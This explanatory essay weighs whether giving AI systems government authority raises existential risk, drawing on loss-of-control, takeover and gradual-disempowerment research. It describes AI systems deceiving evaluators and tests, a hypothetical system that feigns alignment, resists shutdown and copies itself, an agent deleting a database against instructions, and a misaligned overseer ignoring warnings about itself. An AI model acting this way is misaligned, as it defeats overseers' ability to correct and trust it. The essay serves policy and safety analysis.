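# Does Putting AI Systems into Government Raise Existential Risk?

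## What governments delegate to AI, and what counts as an existential risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which usually call for human intelligence, such as writing a letter or judging whether a person qualifies for a payment. Government uses range from a clerk asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph to a system acting on a case that no official looks at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, lists government decision-making among the sectors where AI failures or misuse pose especially serious risks. Whether those risks include existential ones depends on how existential risk is defined and on what a government delegates.

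### Existential risk and lock-in

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He sorts risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and by severity, which runs from barely noticeable through "endurable" to "crushing". A crushing harm kills people or permanently ruins their quality of life. It can happen to a single household, such as a family that loses its home after an agency wrongly stops its payments and may never recover. That is a grave wrong but not an existential risk, which must be crushing and also affect all, or almost all, future generations.

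Most historical disasters fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population, as Bostrom points out, and societies recovered from them. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only killing everyone would end a human history that could continue for another billion years.

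Humanity could also lose that future without going extinct. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia that nobody can undo. Lock-in here means a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse. The dystopia bears most directly on government, since ministries, courts and tax offices could all keep running in it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. She adds that even people who doubt that early extinction would be so very bad are likely to count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe.

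Greaves also points out that someone living through the takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent, because the regime might still fall. People therefore have to judge beforehand how likely an arrangement is to become irreversible, since they cannot wait for proof before responding.

Whether a loss of control is existential depends on its scope as well as its permanence. If a single government permanently lost control of its AI systems, that would be a national disaster. To call it existential, one must also explain how the loss would spread to the rest of humanity, perhaps because many states had delegated the same powers to similar systems, or because that state was strong enough to impose its condition on others. Arguments about AI in government often omit this explanation.

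Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their time on harms more urgent than existential risk, partly on the grounds that AI progress had slowed. Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues reported continued improvement, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, which weakens that part of the argument. The case for addressing the harm AI systems already do to people depends much less on whether progress has slowed.

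### Agents, misalignment and degrees of lost control

A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human oversight. An agent might open a file, query a database, send a message and then decide what to do next. The difference matters in an office because a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistakes.

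A misaligned AI system behaves as if it has aims that its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it is conscious. Bengio and colleagues explain two ways misalignment arises. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. Or a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

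Both have counterparts in public administration. An agency that rewards a system for closing cases may get one that closes cases but serves claimants badly. Whether a system is aligned also depends on whose intentions count. A system that faithfully carries out a minister's unlawful order is aligned with the minister but with nearly no one else, and technical work on making AI do what its user wants will not help the public in that case.

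People define "loss of control" differently enough to misunderstand each other. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where they have the access and opportunity. Developers largely shape the first two conditions, but a government that deploys a system decides much of the third. Bengio and colleagues break the third condition down into how critical the surrounding processes are, what channels the system has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do.

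In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also reported that the length of tasks agents could handle alone had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a judgement of this kind goes out of date quickly.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar, covering risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, illustrate the difference with a coding system that deleted an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the Safety Report's, because people regained control easily.

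To remedy this, they developed a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then divided the range into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of what counts as a national-level event. Bounded loss does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss is permanent and as severe as possible.

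The scale is useful, but it has a weakness that matters a lot for government. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure severity and persistence separately, but they lacked better data and used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore doesn't distinguish a huge loss that a treasury could cover from a cheaper one that nobody could undo. They also tie the top band to extinction in their summary and leave the disempowerment of living people out of scope. For questions about the state, it makes more sense to rank failures by how hard they are to reverse. The lowest level is a single unauthorised action that staff notice and contain. Higher levels are failures that take months and great expense to reverse. The top level is an irreversible, society-wide loss, which is existential if it affects humanity as a whole.

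Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models come to influence more and more decisions. Level 5 on their graded scale means that corrective measures no longer work. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control decays. Passive loss does not require a misaligned system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, similarly argue from safety engineering that the system as a whole can become hazardous even when every AI component operates exactly as its makers trained it to.

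### A ladder of delegated authority

Delegated authority means the decisions and actions that a government lets an AI system take in its name. It comes in rungs:

1. **Drafting and search.** The system finds documents and writes text for an official.
2. **Advice.** The system recommends a decision, and an official makes it.
3. **Approval.** The system prepares the decision, which takes effect once a person approves it.
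4. **Action within limits.** The system decides and acts alone on cases of a certain kind or size.
5. **Command.** The system directs other agencies, or directs force.

A woman who has lost her job might claim housing support. Her bank statement shows a payment from her brother, and the outcome of her claim depends on whether the payment is income or a loan.

At the drafting level, an official reads the file, asks the system for the rule on family loans, has it draft a letter, and makes the decision. If the claimant objects to a refusal, she can argue with someone who knows the reason for it. Mistakes in the drafts reach claimants only as fast as officials send letters without reading them.

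When AI is used for advice, the system reads the file first and recommends refusal on the ground of undeclared income. The official still decides, but starts from that recommendation and may rely on it without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists and engineers call automation bias. The claimant can still ask for reasons, but the official cannot inspect the model that produced some of them. A system that misreads family loans will also skew decisions the same way in every office that uses it, whereas an official who misunderstands them harms only the claimants whose files they handle.

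In the arrangement called a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI decision before it takes effect. This looks much like advice, and the law may treat the two alike, but it changes how much effort each answer takes. The official can agree with one click, but to disagree she must reopen the file and write her own reasons. If she has 240 claims to approve in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, including the one with the brother's loan. Formally she decides every claim, but how much she decides in practice depends on her workload and on what happens to officials who send too many cases back. Errors spread as fast as cases are processed, and a claimant's objection goes to a person who may never have read her file.

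At the next level of delegation, no official approves individual decisions. The agency lets the system settle every claim below a certain sum, and it refuses this one overnight. The claimant can object only by appealing afterwards, when the rent is already due. If the system has misread the rule on family loans, it can repeat the error in every similar claim in the country before the first appeal arrives. Instead of an official's approval, the agency now relies on the cap on the sum, a delay before payments stop, an alarm when refusals jump, and a person with the power and knowledge to halt the system.

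If a system wrongly withheld $1,000 from each of 1.4 million people, the total would reach the national threshold that Stix and colleagues use, but the failure would still be far from existential. The state could find the error, switch the system off and pay the money back. It could do so only if it still had staff who could assess claims, records they could read, and the legal and practical means to take the work back. If an agency has lost all of these, a small error may be harder to correct than a large one would otherwise have been.

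A system with command authority goes beyond deciding a single claim and directs other parts of the state. It might instruct the tax office to recover a debt or order police to a home. The people who receive its instructions may be the only ones left to object. If it directs weapons, there may be no chance to appeal afterwards.

"AI in government" therefore raises separate questions at each level of delegation, and evidence about one level is of little use for judging another. A good record in translating letters does not show that a system can manage a payments budget unsupervised, and an agent that breaks its instructions in a laboratory is poor evidence against a search tool that cannot take actions. Useful questions about any proposal are how much it delegates, how critical the surrounding work is, how capable the system is, and whether the state could return to a lower level of delegation.

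### Premature and dangerous

Critics of government AI often call a deployment both premature and dangerous, but these are different complaints. A deployment is premature if a system gets authority before there is evidence that it can be trusted with that authority and corrected if it fails. This is a complaint about what people know. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside. If the traveller looks inside and finds it empty, the problem is solved. Deploying an untested drafting tool in a housing office is premature in this way, and a few months of careful trials may show whether it can be trusted.

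The trials themselves have to be sound. Bostrom warns that when an analysis yields a very small probability of disaster, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. If A stands for "the analysis is sound" and X for the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests put the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the tests have a basic flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, ten times what the tests suggested. Time alone does not produce good evidence, and flawed tests are a current worry for AI because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

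"Dangerous" here means that a deployment puts human control at risk, which it can do even if the system passes every test. For example, a thoroughly reliable system could let a ruler run the police without police officers. Further evidence of its reliability would make it more useful to him, which would be worse for everyone else.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes further and describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has enough capability, resources and permissions that a single trigger could cause a serious loss of control. The trigger might be misalignment or a malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Nobody can prove in advance that a system has no unknown faults, and no complex technology has ever met that standard. Apollo Research therefore recommends avoiding or delaying this state, and giving up some deployments.

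Societies run airlines and power stations without proof that they contain no unknown faults, because they can usually limit the damage and learn from it. The lack of such proof for AI systems is therefore a full objection only where a failure would be irreversible. Whether it would be depends on how much authority the government delegates, in what setting, and whether it can take that authority back.

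There are four positions on what this means for government. The first is that giving AI government roles makes a takeover by misaligned systems easier, because those roles come with access and permissions that the systems would otherwise have to obtain for themselves. The second is that AI makes citizens and officials dispensable even when it works as ordered. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence with no AI plotting to seize power, or through an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power using AI in place of human supporters. The third, held by advocates of adoption, is that a government without AI is in greater danger, because it would lack the state capacity (the practical ability to understand problems, make decisions and carry them out) that it will need in a world full of AI. The fourth is that government use changes little, because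 any existential risk from AI is either remote or comes mainly from outside government.

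## The case that government posts make a takeover by misaligned AI easier

The argument that government posts would help misaligned AI systems to take over has four premises:

1. Developers cannot yet verify what a capable AI system aims at.
2. A state post gives the system something that a private post does not.
3. A misaligned system could use what the post gives it, or could keep people from taking the post away.
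4. Some losses of control that begin this way are irreversible.

If all four are true of the same system, giving it the post makes an irreversible takeover easier. Someone can accept this and still think a takeover unlikely. The argument concerns systems far more capable than a chatbot that drafts letters, but not so capable that they could take over without a post. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers systems that make and carry out plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy and persuasion.

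### Where the argument comes from

The argument draws on older work about AI in general. Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, described two kinds of failure in *What failure looks like*. Both differ from the familiar picture of a powerful, malicious AI system that takes its makers by surprise. In the slow kind, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which crowds out what they can't. In the sudden kind, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as happens in competitive economies and ecosystems, until they dominate a system and it breaks down.

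A public agency could fail in either way. A tax office can count the money it collects more easily than it can tell whether it treated people fairly. If it keeps extending the role of whichever system brings in the most, it may end up favouring systems that are good at holding on to a role, without anyone intending it. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds a reason why people might not notice. Today, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand the work it will do. AI may take over that job too, and people would then find it hard to follow what many fast, expert systems were doing.

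Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explain why people might give authority to AI systems they do not trust. Military leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of more autonomous weapons if they thought that holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war. Their rivals might take the same risk, though everyone would be safer if nobody took it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that failing to coordinate and stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

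This pressure varies a lot across government. It is strong in defence, intelligence and cyber security, where a rival can take advantage of delay. A licensing office that keeps its clerks faces no such threat. The pressure there comes from budgets and queues, and a minister can resist it by putting up with some complaints.

The people who developed these ideas do not treat a takeover as certain. Christiano guessed on the AXRP podcast (2021) that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which is an average over good and bad outcomes, not the probability of a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues call their premises about power-seeking AI "plausible but not certain".

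### Why developers cannot check a system's aims

A system that behaves well in training may have learned the aim its developers wanted, or it may have learned to behave well when that brings approval. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engine software lowered emissions only under laboratory testing conditions, so accurate test results didn't show what the cars emitted on the road.

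Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes this problem worse. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

Developers partly make up for this by pointing to the safeguards around a model. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a newsletter post, distinguishes arguments that a model has no harmful aims ("alignment arguments") from arguments that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent harm where the model works ("control arguments"). Methods for establishing a model's aims are less mature, and Anthropic relies heavily on control arguments in its reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. In these reports, it examines nine pathways to catastrophic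 harm and claims meaningful, though incomplete, protection against each.

A control argument that holds at a model's developer may fail in a government agency. The model may be safe at the developer's offices because engineers watch it closely and can switch it off. That is weak evidence that the same model would be safe in a payments agency, where it has different permissions and fewer engineers watch it. The agency would need its own control argument.

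States have managed for centuries with officials whose aims nobody can verify, by dividing work among many people who want different things, sometimes report a colleague, and eventually retire. That is a good reason to worry less about the unverifiable aims of a single AI system among human colleagues. It gets weaker as a government gives more offices to copies of one model, because the copies lack the differences that let officials check one another.

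### What a state post adds

Private companies also give AI systems money, data and power over people, so the argument depends on how government posts differ from private ones.

Government posts differ from private ones most clearly in legal authority. A customer refused a loan by a bank's AI system can try another bank, but a taxpayer who receives an assessment from a tax agency's system owes the money, and the state can seize it. A misaligned system with this authority would not have to persuade or trick people into obeying, because the law would already require them to. Taxpayers can usually appeal, but an appeal is of little use if the same system decides it.

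A government post may also give an AI system access to money, records and weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a rogue system that steals cryptocurrency, hires people to do physical work and plays factions off against one another. A system inside a ministry could hire people through routine payments to contractors. It could use tax, health and police records, much of which people are legally required to supply, to work out whom to bribe or threaten. Weapons would let it use force. But companies also hold a lot of money and personal data, so apart from weapons, the state mostly offers more of what a system could find elsewhere.

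People also tend to assume that official instructions are legitimate. A bank will probably refuse an unexplained request from a stranger, but it may comply if the request comes from a ministry through the usual channel. Other agencies comply with such requests every day without asking who or what wrote them. A harmful action could therefore pass as ordinary business for longer.

Secrecy laws shield intelligence services and the military from outside inspection, and outsiders may not even know which AI models they use. A fault in one of those models could last longer before anyone independent enough to object found it. This concern applies to only part of the state, since courts, auditors and journalists can often see more of a licensing office than of a private firm.

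By the list's own logic, I think the most important addition would be a role in overseeing AI, because that role affects whether anyone discovers the misalignment.

 

Governments could use AI to read developers' safety filings, sift incident reports or advise on which systems to buy. A misaligned system in such a job could ignore a warning about itself or another copy of itself. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI system can be both a controller and something that needs controlling. Developers also use AI to oversee AI, but a regulator is supposed to be the check on developers, and few other bodies have the technical staff to catch a regulator's mistakes.

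### One model in many agencies

Correlated failure means that parts of an organisation that should fail independently fail together because they share a cause. Apollo Research gives an example of a shared fault unrelated to misalignment. When users asked the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Every agency using such a model would have the same fault, and none would know until someone typed the string.

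Suppose a government uses one model to pick which tax returns to audit, score bids for public contracts and review the security logs of its computer network. In training, the model has mistakenly learned to treat companies with tidy, machine-readable paperwork as honest.

A fraudulent software firm keeps perfect paperwork, so the model does not pick its tax return for audit. When the firm bids for a contract, its clean tax record and neat bid raise its score, and it wins. Its staff get accounts on the government network and copy files they are not authorized to read. They label everything properly, and the model does not flag the activity when it reviews the logs. An official who looks into the firm finds a clean tax record, a properly awarded contract and no security alerts. She takes these for three separate reasons to trust the firm, but all three exist because the model treats good paperwork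 as a sign of honesty.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, covers both errors in this story. Its researchers used a language model to help generate about 250 ways for oversight to fail, then grouped them into about 30 types. The model that overlooks orderly theft is an example of one type, in which the overseer observes a system's behaviour accurately but has an idea of harm that does not cover the real danger. The official is an example of another, in which the overseer trusts a system because of its past performance and stops scrutinising its output.

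Some arithmetic shows how much protection the government loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each check misses a fraud one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If they share all their blind spots, all three miss it one time in ten. For cases in between, let s be the probability that a shared flaw makes all three miss, and q the probability that a check misses for reasons of its own when there is no shared flaw. Then

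P(all three miss) = s + (1 − s) × q³.

If shared flaws cause three in ten of each check's misses, s is 0.03 and q is about 0.07. About 3% of frauds then get past all three checks. That is about a third of what a single check would miss, whereas three independent checks would miss only a hundredth.

A misaligned model in the same three jobs could favour suppliers that gave it wider access, choose not to audit them, and ignore the traces in the logs. Its copies might not need to communicate, because the same model may make compatible choices in different offices. This scenario is more speculative than the example of the fraudulent firm, which requires only an ordinary flaw in the model.

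Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories separate duties, so that nobody has undue influence over the whole, and couple their systems loosely, so that a fault in one part is less likely to spread. The imaginary government could follow this advice by using a different model for each job. Different models may still share flaws if they learned from similar data, so the government should also have people audit a random sample of the firms the models passed.

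### How a system could keep its post

A system might seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and fewer interruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which even an AI agent sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

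The reasoning is weaker for small tasks than the coffee example suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that systems with simple, easily achievable goals might benefit little from more control over their surroundings. They worry more about systems with ambitious goals and little supervision. A system that renews driving licences would have much less use for extra power than one told to raise national tax revenue.

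They also describe a scenario in which a system becomes hard to remove. A company tests a new system for bad behaviour and retrains it until it passes. But the system has actually learned to preserve itself and to behave as the tests require. After its release it is helpful, because people would shut down an unhelpful system, and users gradually give it more power and less supervision. Eventually so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. It then begins to pursue other goals and protects some of its hardware from being switched off.

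A government could grow dependent on AI without any deception. An agency that automates its casework may stop hiring caseworkers and rewrite its procedures around the software. After some years, switching the system off could leave pensions unpaid, and a minister might hesitate to do it even with good reason to suspect a fault. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues advise against using AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as critical infrastructure.

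Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a parallel with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to the party and whose leaders ended up maintaining the system mainly for its own sake. The parallel supports the claim that people can lose control of an institution they created, even if nobody planned it. It is weaker evidence that such a loss would be irreversible, because the Soviet Union collapsed.

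### When a loss would be irreversible

To be existential, a loss of control would have to be permanent and reach the rest of humanity. Apollo Research distinguishes two difficulties in ending a loss of control: stopping the system from taking further harmful actions and interrupting the harm it has already set in motion. A government might revoke an AI system's access within minutes and still have to deal with police acting on the system's last orders.

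Those who think a loss of control could be permanent point out that AI, unlike a human usurper, does not grow old and can run as copies in many places at once. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rogue AI system, unlike an oil spill, might resist efforts to contain it by making backups of itself in case people deactivated it.

Apollo Research holds that events in one or a few countries could start a permanent, global loss of control. Barrett and colleagues describe two routes to a loss of control. People might deliberately deploy capable AI in critical systems, such as power grids, finance or nuclear command, and then lose control of those systems, or the AI might spread through such systems by itself. Governments that gave AI these roles would be taking the first route, and if many of them bought models from the same few developers, a correlated failure could affect several countries. It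 is fairly easy to see how a loss of control in a great power's nuclear command could become a global disaster, but much harder to see how one in a tax office could.

Apollo Research found 12 concrete scenarios in the literature, but they do not show how much government posts contribute to the outcomes, because Apollo Research sorted them by outcome after finding their causes too intertwined to separate. Four scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The selection may favour extinction because its harm is unusually easy to estimate.

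### Limits on deployment and signs of trouble

Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how advanced those capabilities would have to be. Apollo Research therefore advises policymakers to limit a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which they can control today. Deployment context is where a system works and what it does there. A system that transcribes old documents in a military archive poses a different risk from one that selects military targets. Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, and permissions are what it may do with those means. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post.

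For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. The deployer should grant only the permissions the task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. Deployers should also consider that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more. In a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Apollo Research would reject deployment whatever the benefits.

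The paper calls a setting high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe harm and escalate quickly, for instance because the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. Its initial list consists of critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Ordinary civil administration is not on the list, although the paper mentions "sensitive government settings" elsewhere. By these criteria, a national payments system might qualify, since a fault could spread within hours, but a tax audit that takes two years probably would not.

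Apollo Research expects these limits to erode, because they make systems less useful and competition rewards those who loosen them. Any change to a system's capabilities, setting or permissions can also change the risk, so an agency cannot rely on an assessment made before the last upgrade. The advice is still sound even for people who doubt the takeover argument, because an agent that can open only the licence files it needs will also do less damage if a hacker gets into it.

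Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concentrate on warning signs. They adapt a method that intelligence services use to warn of threats, which distinguishes indicators (signs that would point to a threat) from indications (evidence that those signs have appeared). Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals;
- manipulation of users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour;
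- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goals that succeed in training but cause harm in new situations;
- gradual drift away from aligned behaviour.

Level 0 of the paper's warning scale means that nobody has observed any of the seven indicators. Level 1 means that they have appeared only in research, level 2 that there have been isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 that incidents form consistent patterns. At level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, three or more indicators appear in a single case, and there is evidence of strategic concealment. The paper reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in some form, but concedes that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. Even if the indicators are real, they may not lead to loss of control.

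Government posts could make these signs harder to see. An agent that takes money without permission has made an unauthorised acquisition of resources, but if a ministry gives it the money, there is nothing to report. The higher warning levels also depend on people noticing incidents in real use, which is less likely where deployments are secret or a model reviews its own logs. Tkeshelashvili remarks in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that even in ordinary products, people often dismiss such behaviour as "glitches".

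### From licence renewals to command

Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to renew taxi licences. The agent checks each driver's documents, takes the fee and issues the licence without an official's approval. If the agent runs on a capable general-purpose model, the developer cannot verify its aims any better than if it held a more powerful post. The post also gives the agent slightly more power, because its renewals have legal force and it has access to drivers' addresses and criminal-record checks.

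The rest of the argument mostly fails. An agent with a narrow task and access to one database has few ways to use licences to gain power, and little use for power anyway. If it went wrong, unfit drivers might stay on the road and people could die, but the agency could regain control by withdrawing the licences, bringing back clerks and checking the files again.

This changes if the agent's login details also work on other systems, or if the same model does thousands of other jobs across government. The government should then assess all the model's posts together, because they may be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone.

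All four premises are most plausible for a system with command authority. Its task is broad enough for extra power to be useful, other agencies act on its instructions, and the people who would have to remove it may take orders from it. Whether the loss of control would be permanent still depends on how powerful the state is, how many other states have given AI systems such authority, and whether anyone outside the system can still act.

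How much authority an AI system is given is an imperfect guide to this risk, however. A system that advises a regulator on which AI models are safe has less formal authority than one that renews taxi licences on its own, but its mistakes could let misaligned systems into far more powerful posts. A government that accepts the takeover argument could reasonably let AI renew taxi licences but refuse to let any one model both do the state's work and check it.

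## The case that a state run by AI stops needing its people

Two arguments hold that ordinary people could permanently lose control of their state even if developers solved misalignment and every AI system in government did what its superiors asked. Both start from the claim that states serve their people partly because they cannot run without them. The first argument describes gradual disempowerment, which could begin with governments replacing staff with AI for everyday reasons such as cost. The second describes a faster route, an AI-enabled coup.

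### What states need from their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a state could slowly stop needing its people. According to the paper, people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with what they want partly by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But all of these systems also depend on human work and judgement, so they break down if they treat people badly enough. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that, for the state, this dependence may be an even more important safeguard than elections. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

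A government needs the taxes on what its people earn and spend, so it has a reason to want them educated and productive. It needs officials, who use their own judgement when they apply its rules, and soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. It also needs most people to obey the law and pay their taxes willingly, because it cannot force everyone. The sociologist Charles Tilly, on whom Kulveit and colleagues draw, argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A ruler who needs a motivated army and skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

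Dictators also depend on people, at least to staff their secret police. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Both became democracies two generations later.

"Rentier states", which get most of their revenue from outside income such as oil sales, are the best evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect profits from AI to have a similar effect.

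Oil states are an imperfect comparison. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so outside income may do more to keep democracy from developing than to destroy it where it already exists. But Norway still needs its people to work as teachers, tax inspectors and soldiers, because oil replaces only their taxes. The argument about AI concerns a state that has replaced their work as well.

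### What AI would replace

Today a government loses tax revenue when workers are badly taught or emigrate. If AI systems did most of the work in the economy, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generated, so these losses would be very small, and a finance minister could come to see schools as a cost with no return.

Governments would replace officials because AI systems work around the clock, apply policy more consistently and may cost less in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason that politicians are less likely to mention, which is that an AI system does not take bribes, build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction, as long as its controllers keep control of it. Most citizens would welcome less bribery, but the government would also lose its honest officials, who are often the ones who would object to a bad order.

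Security forces restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers and police come from the population, so if the government harms the population too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance would weaken a third, the threat of revolt, because a government that could predict unrest could stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

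Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents. In time, AI systems might also draft legislation, interpret it and judge cases. Law written by and for machines could become too complex for people to use. The woman whose housing claim depended on a payment from her brother might not understand the rule on family loans without an AI system to explain it.

A government might foresee all this and go ahead anyway, because it faces the same pressure from rivals that drives arms races. Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure in economic planning and diplomacy as well as defence.

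### From lost influence to lost livelihoods

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Life may be good under relative disempowerment, with less crime and petty corruption, better public services, and elections held on schedule. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but their members need more AI to review the government's AI systems. People have less influence, and a government would lose less by cutting back their rights.

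Under absolute disempowerment, people lose their basic freedoms and perhaps the means to live. The state might pursue its own survival and treat citizens as a nuisance to manage. It might regard human decisions as a source of error or a security risk, and stop letting people make them at all. AI-run businesses could also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even in a booming economy.

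The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the most speculative part of the argument. A very rich state could feed and house its citizens for a small share of its income, even if it had no use for them. Proponents reply that nothing would make it continue. If it stopped, people could not strike, withhold taxes or win over the army. Their comfort would depend entirely on goodwill, or on instructions someone had once given the AI systems.

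At its extreme, the same process could end in human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate their operations and prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster. Eventually these companies trade only with each other and have no human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect human life, and their activity becomes harmful. A government would normally step in, but one that depended on those companies for tax revenue would be reluctant to.

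Critch thinks there is a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to its extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He places most of that probability in the 2030s. This is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has a model that could check it. Staff at the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours are much less definite, writing in their profile of the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*, that they "feel very uncertain" how likely any of these scenarios are.

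### Why it is not enough to align each system

A government might use three AI systems that all follow their instructions. The first, at the treasury, advises cutting adult education because educated workers no longer bring in much revenue. The second sends police patrols where it predicts trouble, which is often where people gather to protest. The third drafts regulations in a form that other AI systems can process quickly. Officials asked for each of these things and are pleased with the results. None of the systems has a hidden aim, yet citizens end up with less education, less room to protest and laws they cannot read. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that a society can drift away from human interests while each AI system in it follows its instructions.

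If AI took people's jobs, the state could compensate by taxing AI's owners and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem to the state instead of solving it. People would live on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes, so they would lose leverage over it just as it gained leverage over them. The payments might still be worth making, since the alternative might be poverty, but recipients would need some other source of leverage over the government.

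"Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from gradually losing influence to AI. Its suggestions include measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democratic procedures faster and more representative. The paper argues that rules limiting AI would probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by getting round it, and a country that follows such a rule alone may grow weaker than countries that don't.

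### Objections to the slow version

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expects AI systems to remain divided among many owners and countries, which would keep one another in check, and he sees no reason to think the systems would band together against people.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes these objections and answers them. He agrees that no single group of people was ever in charge, but argues that the overall result had to suit many people because people made the decisions and did the work. He also points out that competition between AI systems is enough for the argument to hold, even if they never band together, because an organisation that makes its AI wait for human approval will lose to one that does not.

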